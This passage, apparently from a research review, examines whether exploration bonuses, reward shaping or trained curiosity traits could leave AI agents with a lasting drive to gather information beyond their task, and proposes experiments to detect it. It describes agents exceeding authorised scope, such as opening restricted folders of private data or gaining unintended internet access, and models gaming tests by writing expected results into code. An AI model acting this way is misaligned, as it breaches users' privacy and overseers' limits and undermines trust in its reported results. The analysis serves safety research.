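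Amayuelas and colleagues describe systems that come closer. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results arrive, and chooses actions with an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery comes nearest to an agent rewarded for gaining information. It asks a language model how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change in belief to decide which hypotheses to pursue next. This reward guides the search but does not update the model's weights.

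Part of this dispute is about terminology, and Dai and colleagues' bonus improves maths scores whatever it is called. The distinction still matters for predicting which habits a model might keep after training, because writing varied proofs is a different habit from seeking out facts. The test for the third condition is limited here because it assumes that the learning signal is a separate part of the running agent that an experimenter can switch off. An agent that had learned from a training bonus to prefer informative actions would have no such part, because the preference would be in its policy.

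### Curiosity within the context window

The main objection to this argument is that language models do learn while in use. Through in-context learning, a model's predictions can become more accurate as results accumulate in the context, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions. They deny that it satisfies the third, because better predictions do not by themselves make an agent choose actions in order to learn. They also deny that it satisfies the fourth, because the improvement disappears with the context.

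Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether in-context learning could supply the missing motive. They first trained a sequence model ρ to predict observations in many randomly generated environments, and then froze it. Next they trained a separate policy to collect observations that improved the frozen model's predictions. One of their rewards for an observation $s_t$ is

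$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \Big[ \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t) \Big]$$

This measures how much worse the model predicts the rest of the episode without $s_t$ in its context. The model doesn't need retraining, because the program only has to run it with and without that observation.

Flipping the fair coin from the earlier example earns no reward, because one flip doesn't help to predict the next. The first flip of the coin that lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time has an information gain of 0.531 bits. If only one more flip follows, its average reward is 0.320 bits, rising towards 0.531 as more flips follow. A second reward measures how much more probable the model would consider the same result if the agent repeated the action. If the first flip lands heads, the model's probability of heads rises from 50% to 82%, so this reward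 is 0.714 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average, the first reward never exceeds the true information gain and the second never falls below it.

These proofs hold only if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. Suppose a tossed coin stays on the table and the agent looks at it twice. The first look earns 1 bit because it makes the second predictable, although the agent has learned nothing about how the world works. An agent could keep earning this reward by tossing and looking forever, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. The researchers prove more generally that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment with both randomness and lasting states.

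The experiments used three settings that avoid the problem. In one, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and measurements in some squares of a checkerboard were very noisy. Policies trained on either new reward performed as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate. A policy trained on surprise sought out the noisy squares and did worse than random choice. Results were similar in noisy versions of a code-breaking game and a game about the rules for transforming stones, where policies trained on surprise again did worse than random choice.

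So an agent can meet the third condition with a model that learns only in context, at least in simple settings. Searching a fixed collection of documents fits the assumption because the same query always returns the same text, but editing a codebase does not, because each change affects what later commands do. The experiments also used small models built for the purpose, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models are often poorly calibrated, which would distort the reward.

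The fourth condition is still not met, but it concerns what the agent has learned rather than how it behaves. These policies lose everything they found out about a particular function or code when the context is cleared. But their way of choosing informative actions is stored in their weights, and they apply it to the next problem without receiving a reward.

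## How a training bonus could become a lasting drive

A persistent information drive has to go beyond what the task repays. An example with invented numbers shows how that would look from outside.

### Buying answers to questions

An assistant has an 80% chance of correctly answering a user's yes-or-no question, and a right answer scores 1. Before answering, it can ask the user up to three questions, each of which lowers its score by 0.05. The first, second and third questions would raise its chance of being right to 90%, 93% and 94%, and would remove about 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 bits of uncertainty. The table shows how much each choice is worth to an assistant that values only its score, and to two that also value information for its own sake.

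| Questions asked | Chance of a right answer | Worth if only the answer matters | Worth at 0.5 per bit | Worth at 2 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 90% | **0.85** | 0.975 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.83 | **1.005** | 1.53 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.79 | 0.985 | **1.57** |

The first assistant asks once, because a second question would add 0.03 but carry a penalty of 0.05. The assistant that values information at 0.5 per bit asks twice, and the one that values it at 2 per bit asks three times. A second question is worthwhile only if the assistant values information above 0.2 per bit, so a weaker drive would not show up in this task.

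The assistant that asks three times is right most often, so a developer who measured only accuracy would rank it first. But it scores 0.79 on the task, below the 0.80 it would have scored by asking nothing.

An assistant that asks twice may value information for its own sake, or it may only want to be right. If it believed that a right answer was worth 2, a second question would add 0.06, enough for it to ask twice just to be right. One test is to let the assistant give up some reward to see a hidden coin toss that has no bearing on the answer. An assistant that values information at 0.5 per bit would give up as much as 0.5, while one that wants only to be right would give up nothing. Changing the deduction for each question to 0.15 would also reveal whether asking twice is just a habit. The assistant that values information would then ask once, the one that wants only to be right would not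 ask at all, and one with the habit would still ask twice.

There are at least four ways training could produce an assistant that asks too many questions. The bonus might stay on, the agent might learn the wrong goal from its successes, a search over reward functions might select one that rewards curiosity, or developers might train curiosity in on purpose.

### A bonus that stays on

If the assistant still earns 0.5 per bit in the last update of training, asking twice earns it the most reward, and training pushes it towards doing so. For this to happen, the designer only has to leave the bonus on, perhaps because scores looked better with it.

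The damage can be far larger than an extra question. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward, and at each step it has only a small chance ε of moving to the next state, a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

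With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer sets the reward for standing on the stepping stone to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because the stone is on the way to the goal. A round trip now earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying on the stone earns 5 per step, so the best policy is to stay there forever. Under the original reward, an agent that does this loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

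Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this world. Suppose a reward function mixes into each state's reward a fixed share of the state's value, which is the reward the state leads to later. However small the share, the best policy under this reward function ends up on the stepping stone if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect, but have not proved, the same failure in other environments where the agent cannot often reach the most rewarding states but can easily repeat some useful step that gives less reward than average.

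Gathering information often fits the description, since an assistant can hand in a report only once but can always look up another source. The comparison is imperfect because the stepping stone gives the same reward every time, whereas a lifetime bonus fades. An episodic bonus, or an endless supply of new documents, would be a closer match.

A designer can also reward information-seeking without meaning to. Many reward functions for language models are learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Someone may prefer the conversation in which the assistant asked a good question because they expect a better answer to follow. The usual method for learning the reward assumes that people judge each output only by the reward in the part they have seen. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, then with enough data the learned reward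 ranks policies exactly as if the value of each state were its reward. The reward model would then reward the assistant for asking a question even if no better answer followed.

Something like this happened in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the game Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed a ladder on its way to the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The means in that case was a position rather than a piece of information, but the mechanism would be the same.

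In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately rewarding an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal. The agent would be rewarded for how many different forms it can reliably turn its stored knowledge into, a version of empowerment directed inward. One part of the agent would curate the stored knowledge for this reward, and another would use that knowledge to earn task rewards. New knowledge would enter the store only after proving useful in some task, which limits pointless collecting. But the curating part's reward would continue from task to task, so the intended result is a lasting preference for flexible knowledge. The paper includes a worked example about melodies but no experiments.

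### Learning the wrong goal from success

A bonus might leave an agent with a lasting drive even if the designer later removes the bonus. This could happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that was only correlated with the intended one during training.

Suppose every training task allows the assistant only one question. The assistant that values only a right answer asks it, and so does the one that values information at 0.5 per bit. Both earn a task reward of 0.85, so training on that reward favors neither. They behave differently only when a user lets them ask three questions, or gives them a search engine and a folder of private files.

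Even without an exploration bonus, an agent could develop a lasting drive to seek information, because information is often useful. A bonus makes this more plausible by strengthening information-seeking before the agent's first success. In a footnote to *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an AI that earned rewards early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information.

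For a training bonus to become a lasting drive, information and success must go together almost everywhere in training. Suppose the training tasks offer three questions, each with a penalty of 0.05, and an assistant that asks two earns 0.83 instead of the 0.85 it would earn by asking one. Training on the task reward then discourages the second question, but only weakly, because the difference is 0.02. If questions carry no penalty, training encourages more of them, since each one raises the chance of a right answer a little. A developer who doesn't penalize searches would therefore be rewarding the agent for searching until nothing more could help.

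It is not obvious what the wrong goal would be. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the agent need not come to care about the reward. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that an agent rewarded for novelty will want novelty or the reward itself. On his account, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later found the button that delivers the reward, it would have no particular reason to press it.

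Turner also argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that aim at reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that pursue this as their goal.

By this argument, an exploration bonus is more likely to produce a habit, like the delivery robot's habit of turning in at open doors, than a general desire for information. An agent with a habit of opening unread files might give up nothing to see the hidden coin. But it could keep opening files after the bonus ended, because it was never opening them to get the bonus.

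Turner limited his argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. Critics object that the most capable agents will plan, and that language models that cheat on their tests are already pursuing reward. Turner replies that a model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to score well, but that this does not show it wants the reward signal itself. He concedes that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about people who love learning for its own sake, so reinforcement learning may not have to create curiosity from nothing either.

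### A search that selects for curiosity

Evolution is the one process known to have produced a lasting drive to explore, and it did so by changing what animals find rewarding. The simulations by Satinder Singh and others that Barto describes imitate this process. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, they write the search for the best reward function as

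$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward function r, and F(h) is its fitness, such as the amount of food it ate. The agent never receives F and only tries to maximise r.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes that could contain food. To eat, it had to open a closed box and act immediately, before the food escaped. No food appeared in the first half of its life of 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a reward of 0.5 or 0.3 just after eating, depending on how many boxes were open. The rest of the time it gave a penalty, which was 0.01 if the agent had just opened a box and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes while they were empty, and had already learned to open them when food appeared. Some other reward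 functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

In another experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm, which it could see only when it was on the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward combined eating with a payment for doing things the bird had not done recently:

$$r = w_{\text{food}} \times \text{fed} + w_{\text{new}} \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

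Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, and "fed" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise. Repeating an action after one step gives no novelty reward, while repeating it after ten gives 0.9 times the novelty weight. The best reward function had a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on food. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward function ate 409 worms on average, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and about one for birds rewarded only for eating.

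The bird rewarded only for eating did so badly because it planned as if its current observation were all it needed to know. It could not take account of which corridors it had just searched, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. The novelty reward made up for this by sending it round the corridors in turn. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations, including a life too short to learn everything.

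This conclusion also suggests that a search gains less by making an agent curious when the agent is more capable, and could stop selecting curiosity altogether. A bird that remembered its last few visits could work out where the worm might be and would search those places just to eat. The paper quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. They argue that an agent that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants, and that valuing things like eating for their own sake helps only when that understanding is missing.

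The bird's novelty bonus also has to last. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and Singh and colleagues note that its influence fades with continued learning. The best policy for a bird that plans badly and is rewarded only for food is to get stuck, so a shaping bonus could not keep it exploring. If an agent's limitations make permanent exploration useful, the designer has to choose between a bonus that changes the agent's lasting behaviour and one that cannot help for long.

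If such a search did select curiosity, that curiosity would probably be broad. Barto argues that evolution can build in only what stays useful across many generations and environments. It might make exploring rewarding, but each animal would still have to learn where this year's food is.

Modern AI developers mostly write their reward functions by hand. They do compare bonuses and keep the ones that raise scores, as in the program described earlier that chose between several bonuses during training. But this search is much smaller, and it selects a reward function, which normally stays in the trainer's code, rather than a desire within the agent.

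### Curiosity as a character trait

Developers can also make a model curious because they want it to stay that way. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits that the company began training into its language models with Claude 3. The training works as follows:

1. Researchers write a list of traits, mostly as first-person statements. One example is "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives".
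2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values.
3. Claude reads the traits and writes several replies to each message.
4. Claude ranks its replies by how well they fit the traits.
5. Researchers train a preference model on these rankings and use it to train Claude.

This reward is higher for replies that sound like those of a curious character, and no part of it measures novelty, prediction error or information. Anthropic describes the aim as genuine curiosity about the views and values of the people Claude talks with, which is very different from wanting to read every file on a server. The company wants the traits to be tendencies rather than strict rules, and its researchers check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

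Of the four ways to produce a lasting drive, only this one is intended to make the trait last, so nobody will plan to remove it later. But the training might change what the model says without changing what it does. A model can learn to ask interested questions without valuing the answers. In the earlier example, this model might ask the user a friendly second question but pay nothing to see the hidden coin.

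The trait could also generalise further than its designers intended. In the human writing that language models learn from, people who ask thoughtful questions often also look through things they don't have permission to open. A model trained to talk like such a person might act like one when it has tools. This is a guess, and the description of the training contains no evidence for or against it.

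### Whether a capable agent would need the drive

If advanced AI cannot work without a curiosity drive, developers will have to accept one. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, thinks such systems will probably need one at first. An AI that starts with no knowledge cannot work out which information would be useful, so something has to push it to explore. He expects programmers to write a curiosity term into the reward function by hand, as they did for Montezuma's Revenge. In a comment on his *We need a field of reward function design* (2025), he lists curiosity drive and reward shaping among the ideas that such a field should study. He doubts that curiosity would be enough, because an AI with no other guidance might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

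Byrnes regards a curiosity drive as bad for alignment, the effort to make an AI want what its designers intend. He imagines an AI deciding whether to rescue him from a burning house, and does not want it to feel torn because it is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. Elon Musk, by contrast, has proposed that curiosity would make an AI safer.

Byrnes thinks it may be possible to turn the curiosity drive off once the AI knows enough. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for surprises because it had learned that this helps. People likewise read very boring books to help them do something they want to do. One critic replied that circumstances change, and that an AI without curiosity would miss things, such as a fire hose nearby. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program needs a built-in desire to protect its queen. AlphaZero learned when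 to protect its queen because doing so helped it win, and a capable AI could learn when to look around in the same way.

Byrnes's argument that the drive is needed early applies to a system that learns from scratch, and he does not extend it to language models. These models begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, and the search agent described earlier already varied its searches without a bonus.

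Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity has no reason to acquire it. In their account, curiosity leads humans to seek useful information, but an agent can also do this by estimating the value of information. They compare a drug that makes an AI enjoy discovery to one that makes a driver enjoy opening car doors. The driver already opens doors whenever it is useful, and on the drug might open and close them all day without going anywhere.

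One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery in advance. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find treasure that no estimate would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people's sense of which oddities deserve attention comes from past experience, collected by evolution. An AI could study past lucky discoveries, notice that investigations that take little effort sometimes prove valuable for reasons nobody could foresee, and set aside time for them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is poorly tuned, since students often find the useful mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor.

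This reply assumes a very capable reasoner. The bird in the corridors could not have made such a calculation, and a crude reward for novelty served it much better than wanting only food. The two positions are compatible, because weak agents may need a drive that strong ones could do without. Yudkowsky and Soares consider pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence but not a certain one, and they allow that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

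They also suggest that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. Whether it would do so depends on the kind of drive. Suppose the assistant that values information at 0.5 per bit could delete that value. Its future self would then ask one question instead of two. By the assistant's current values, deleting the drive is worth 0.975 and keeping it is worth 1.005, so it would keep the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to explain why an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness. An assistant that wants only right answers and asks twice out of habit would have a reason to drop the habit, since doing so would raise its result from 0.83 to 0.85, provided it noticed the habit and was able to change it.

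## Testing whether a trained agent seeks information beyond its task

A trained agent that keeps exploring may have a habit or a goal, as described earlier. It may also have a skill, meaning that it seeks information only when this helps with the task. All three look the same as long as information is useful and carries no penalty, so an experiment has to change one of those conditions to distinguish them.

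### Exploration policies in new places

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents on an exploration bonus with no task, froze their policies and moved them to places they had never seen. The bonus was

$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

where s′ is the state the agent reaches, c is the change its action made to the surroundings, and N is the number of times each has occurred. Suppose the agent bumps into a wall in a spot it has seen 100 times, and "no change" has occurred 400 times. It earns 1/500, or 0.002. Opening a door might earn 1/(2 + 2), or 0.25, if the agent has seen both the change and the resulting state only twice.

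The researchers also reset the counts at random times, so the bonus never died away. With a discount factor of 0.99, their rule allows a reset at most once every 100 steps on average.

In the main experiment, Parisi and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls, then tested the frozen policies in ten grid worlds, seven of them new, for 100 episodes each. They counted how often an agent changed something in a new way and how often it happened to reach the goal, which had never been rewarded. The policy trained on their bonus made new changes and reached the goal in all ten worlds, including mazes with keys hidden inside boxes, which the agent had never met in training.

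A policy trained on visit counts alone reached the goal mainly in worlds it had already encountered. Policies trained on prediction error or random network distillation (RND) acted almost at random. Parisi and colleagues explain that the grid worlds are so simple that the prediction models learned them quickly, and the reward vanished before the policy had learned to explore.

The result was similar in realistic 3-D scenes. After 2 million steps in one simulated apartment, the agent was placed in seven other scenes with different layouts, lighting and furniture. It visited more than twice as many places as any agent trained on another bonus. In many scenes, those other agents covered less ground than an agent moving at random.

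These experiments show that a policy can retain a tendency to explore and apply it in unfamiliar places without any reward. The Super Mario policy described earlier also did this, but a change of colours disrupted it. The experiments don't show that the tendency would survive further training, because a frozen policy cannot unlearn anything. The agents also didn't have to give anything up in order to explore. The simplest description of their behaviour is a broad habit of trying things that can be moved or opened.

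### When a task reward takes over

Parisi and colleagues also used the frozen policy to help an agent learn tasks. They added its preferences to those of a new network trained on the task reward:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{softmax}\big(f_{\text{task}}(s,a) + f_{\text{explore}}(s,a)\big)$$

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. At first the agent mostly explores, but as the task network finds rewards, its scores grow and outweigh the frozen ones. The exploring part stays in the finished agent, though. If it scores opening a box 3 points higher than walking past, and the task network adds nothing to either score, the agent opens 95% of the boxes it meets. If opening boxes makes no difference to the task, the task reward doesn't train the agent to stop. The researchers mention that a designer can shrink the exploring part over time when exploration conflicts with the task.

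In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) trained Atari agents for up to 16 billion frames on the Never Give Up reward alone. Part of that reward resets every episode, so the agents were still exploring when this stage ended. The researchers then trained the whole policy on the game's own score for up to 5 billion frames. They report that an agent that started from the exploring policy learned faster than one trained from scratch, but that its exploratory behaviour was "quickly disregarded" once it encountered task rewards.

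This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training on a task can remove an exploring habit, but the comparison rests mainly on game scores, not on a count of how much each agent still explored. Some of the habit may have survived training. In versions of Ms Pac-Man and H.E.R.O. with changed scoring, agents that started with pre-trained weights often learned faster but finished with lower scores. Across the Atari games, loading every weight worked less well than loading all but the network's final layers, which turn the features detected by earlier layers into a choice of action. A lower final score may come from leftover exploring or from some other poor starting point that training never escaped.

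Campos and colleagues tried a second arrangement to keep the exploring behaviour. A new agent learned the task while a frozen copy of the explorer stayed available. At random moments the copy took control for a number of steps, and the new agent could also choose to let it pick a single action. On 12 games, this raised the median score from 196 to 368, on a scale where 100 is human performance. Removing either use of the copy reduced the median to 224.

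The new agent called on the copy most often early in training and less often later. The researchers suggest that the explorer wandered too much between rewards and that the agent found shorter routes. In these games, discounting makes a reward worth less when a detour delays it. The agent therefore used exploration to reach rewards and mostly stopped when it had a better way to reach them. An agent that loses nothing by taking extra steps would have less reason to stop exploring.

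### Exploring for the task reward alone

If agents can learn to explore without a bonus, exploration in an agent trained with a bonus does not prove that the bonus caused it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to play two simple games using only the task reward. In one game, the model chose between three slot machines. In the other, Frozen Lake, it moved across a grid with holes and earned more for reaching the goal in fewer steps.

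The machines' payouts or the layout of the lake stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The model's input included its recent actions and their results, so it could use information from one episode in the next. The table shows its score for different average numbers of episodes between changes. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches an agent given the payouts or layout in advance.

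| Average episodes before a change | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With 30 episodes between changes, the model beat two standard methods on the slot machines. Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one, scored 0.61, and ε-greedy scored 0.50. When the model could see only the last 32 tokens of its history, its slot-machine score fell to −0.05. On Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, cutting the history from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

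Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the environment stops repeating or the agent cannot remember, but their scores support only a weaker claim. When the payouts change after every episode, earlier learning is useless, and the two standard methods also scored about zero. A low score in that condition could mean either that the model stopped exploring or that it explored without benefit. A sharper test would train an agent in a stable environment, move it to one that changes constantly, and count how often it still tries unfamiliar options.

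The researchers also trained a version to maximize reward only within the current episode, so it had no incentive to collect information for later ones. Its score on Frozen Lake fell to 0.41, as expected if some of the exploring had been for the sake of later episodes, but its score on the slot machines hardly changed. They attribute the slot machine result to the model choosing erratically when it had little evidence and more steadily as evidence built up, which resembles Thompson sampling. An agent can therefore appear to investigate its options without aiming to gain information.

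The rest of the behaviour is best described as a skill, because the agent explored to earn more reward later. But all its training data came from random actions, so it never had to find rewards by its own exploration. It would have failed on a long combination lock, a task where only one long sequence of actions earns the reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies another limit: agents trained on their total reward over many episodes can fail to explore at all when exploring means giving up reward in early episodes.

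Designers can avoid this by training exploration separately, but the choice of objective matters. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that earlier exploration objectives of this kind led agents to gather information irrelevant to the task. Their own method first identifies the information the task requires and then rewards the agent for recovering only that, so an agent trained this way would have had less practice in collecting information it cannot use.

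### Moving the coin

An experiment on goals offers a way to tell these possibilities apart. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same reward as one that pursued the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles competently.

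The agent still played well in the new levels, which suggests that its mistake came from what it had learned to pursue. If it had also started falling into pits, the new levels might simply have confused it. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

A second experiment is closer to the case of information because the agent collected keys, which were a means to a reward, as information usually is. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up every key made sense. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

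Neither result shows whether the agent had a goal or a habit, because running right and picking up keys could both be well-practised responses. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could block the agent's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome.

### A curiosity score for language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, include curiosity among five motives that could lead a language model away from what people want. They define it as a drive to explore "beyond the assigned task or authorised scope", which is close to a persistent information drive. They measured it in 13 models with two tasks:

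- The model receives 200 ambiguous requests. Its score is the share to which it responds with a clarifying question.
- The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown has a cost to safety. Its score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

The curiosity score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues found it generally lower than the scores for the other motives. Sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) and bias in favour of AI scored highest, at around 0.5 or above in many models. Self-preservation and power-seeking scored in between and varied more. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers chose to retrain every motive that scored above 0.3, which excluded curiosity.

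The first task is a poor measure of the motive as defined. Someone who asks for "a good table" may mean furniture or a spreadsheet, and a clarifying question is often the most helpful reply. It stays within the assigned task and lets the user decide what to do next. Suppose one model asks for clarification on 160 of the 200 requests and never chooses dangerous exploration. It scores (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. Another model never asks but chooses dangerous exploration in 60 of the 150 questions. It scores (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, so the reckless model is rated half as curious as the careful one.

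The second task fits the definition better, but it measures only what a model says it would choose. The model gives up nothing and learns nothing when it picks an answer. The low ranking of curiosity is also hard to interpret, because each of the five motives has a different test. A score of 0.2 on one test and 0.5 on another does not mean that the first motive is weaker, since the first test may be harder to score highly on.

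Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 across models between their overall risk score and failures in simulated scenarios. But that score combines all five motives with other measurements, so the correlation does not validate the curiosity component. They also compared Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average of the five motives by 18% to 33%, but an average leaves the change in curiosity itself unclear.

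One scenario comes closer to testing behaviour. An agent has to summarise pages from an approved list, and a link leads to a restricted folder of private data. It would be useful to know how many agents open the folder, but the reported failure rate does not measure this, because a run counts as a failure only if it also meets another condition.

The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may score differently. The comparison also provides no evidence about exploration bonuses, because the models differ in many other ways, including data, size and training.

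### Agents that pass over useful information

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents showed too little interest in information. The researchers placed complete solutions where the agents would come across them. In the two benchmarks that test terminal work and software repair, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, the help text listed a command that would return the full solution. Each agent had ten attempts per task.

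| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | More than 90% | At most 6% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to notice and investigate something unexpected but relevant. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench. After seeing a solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them solve more tasks but investigate less.

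The training data also affected how often the agent used the planted solution. The researchers trained two versions of the same model, one on AppWorld tasks and the other on a wider range of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the first used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs and the second in 6.3%. The AppWorld-trained version was more likely to solve a task on a single attempt (44% versus 35%), but slightly less likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. So ordinary training choices can change how much an agent investigates, even without an exploration bonus.

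These agents show little sign of a drive to investigate everything they find. However, a model may leave a file called "solution.sh" unopened because opening it looks like cheating. Good conduct would then lower its score on this test, whereas it raises the clarifying-question score used by Huang and colleagues. Planting a file of useful notes that nobody could mistake for an answer sheet would avoid this problem.

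Incidents outside such experiments are even harder to interpret. If a research model gains internet access that nobody meant to give it, it may have sought that access to complete its task, so the incident alone isn't evidence of an exploration drive. To connect an incident to an exploration bonus, investigators would need to know what rewards the model received in training and whether a similar model trained without the bonus does the same thing.

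### Five tests for a persistent drive

A convincing test would start by removing the bonus and continuing to train the agent on the task reward alone. The experimenter saves the agent at several points during this training and measures how much each saved version explores. If exploration falls to the level of an agent that never had a bonus, the training has erased the tendency to explore. If it levels off above that, some of the tendency has lasted, though it could be either a habit or a goal. The test would also measure exploration in situations that the task training did not cover, where the tendency could survive without affecting the score.

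The next test puts a price on information. Suppose a piece of information raises the agent's expected task score by ΔV and removes I bits of uncertainty. An agent that also values information at λ per bit will buy it at any price below ΔV + λI. If the highest price it will pay is c, then

$$\lambda = \frac{c - \Delta V}{I}$$

If a search raises the expected score by 0.02 and removes 0.4 bits of uncertainty, and the agent keeps searching until the penalty per search passes 0.10, it accepts a penalty up to 0.08 larger than the expected gain. It therefore appears to value information at 0.08/0.4, or 0.2 per bit. An agent that searches the same amount at every penalty is more likely acting out of habit, and one that stops at 0.02 is searching only to raise its score. For a language model, the experimenter first has to check that the penalty affects its behavior. A line in the prompt about losing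 points may have no effect, while making each search use up one of a limited number of tool calls may.

An agent can also give up a lot for information because it values being right too highly or overestimates what the search will find, as with the assistant that bought answers to questions. The third test therefore offers information that cannot help, like the result of the hidden coin toss in that example. It should also offer a dull alternative for which the agent must give up the same amount, such as a button that repeats a fact already on the screen. If the agent presses both equally often, it values pressing buttons or does so by habit.

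The fourth test gives the agent access to information it does not need for its task. For example, the agent might have to correct one spreadsheet on a machine that also holds a folder of invented personnel records. It could reasonably open the folder once to look for something relevant if it does not know what is inside, but doing so is much harder to justify after it has read a label that describes the contents and puts them out of bounds. The experimenter can then lock the folder. If the agent looks for another way in, and gives up part of its task to do so, it is acting as if access were a goal.

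These tests can identify the cause only if the experimenter also varies the bonus. The fifth test trains several agents from the same starting weights, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps. Some get no bonus, some get one that fades over training, and some get one that restarts every episode. Another group should receive random extra rewards, as in Pathak and colleagues' control for their curiosity module, to check whether any disturbance to training has the same effect.

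The number of training runs matters more than the number of trials. If agents trained without an exploration bonus open a folder they don't need for their task in 5% of trials, and agents trained with one do so in 10%, it takes about 435 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if all the trials in each group come from a single agent, they show only that those two agents differ, which could be an accident of training. With five separately trained agents in each group, if the bonus had no effect, the chance that all five with it would explore more than all five without it is 1 in 252.

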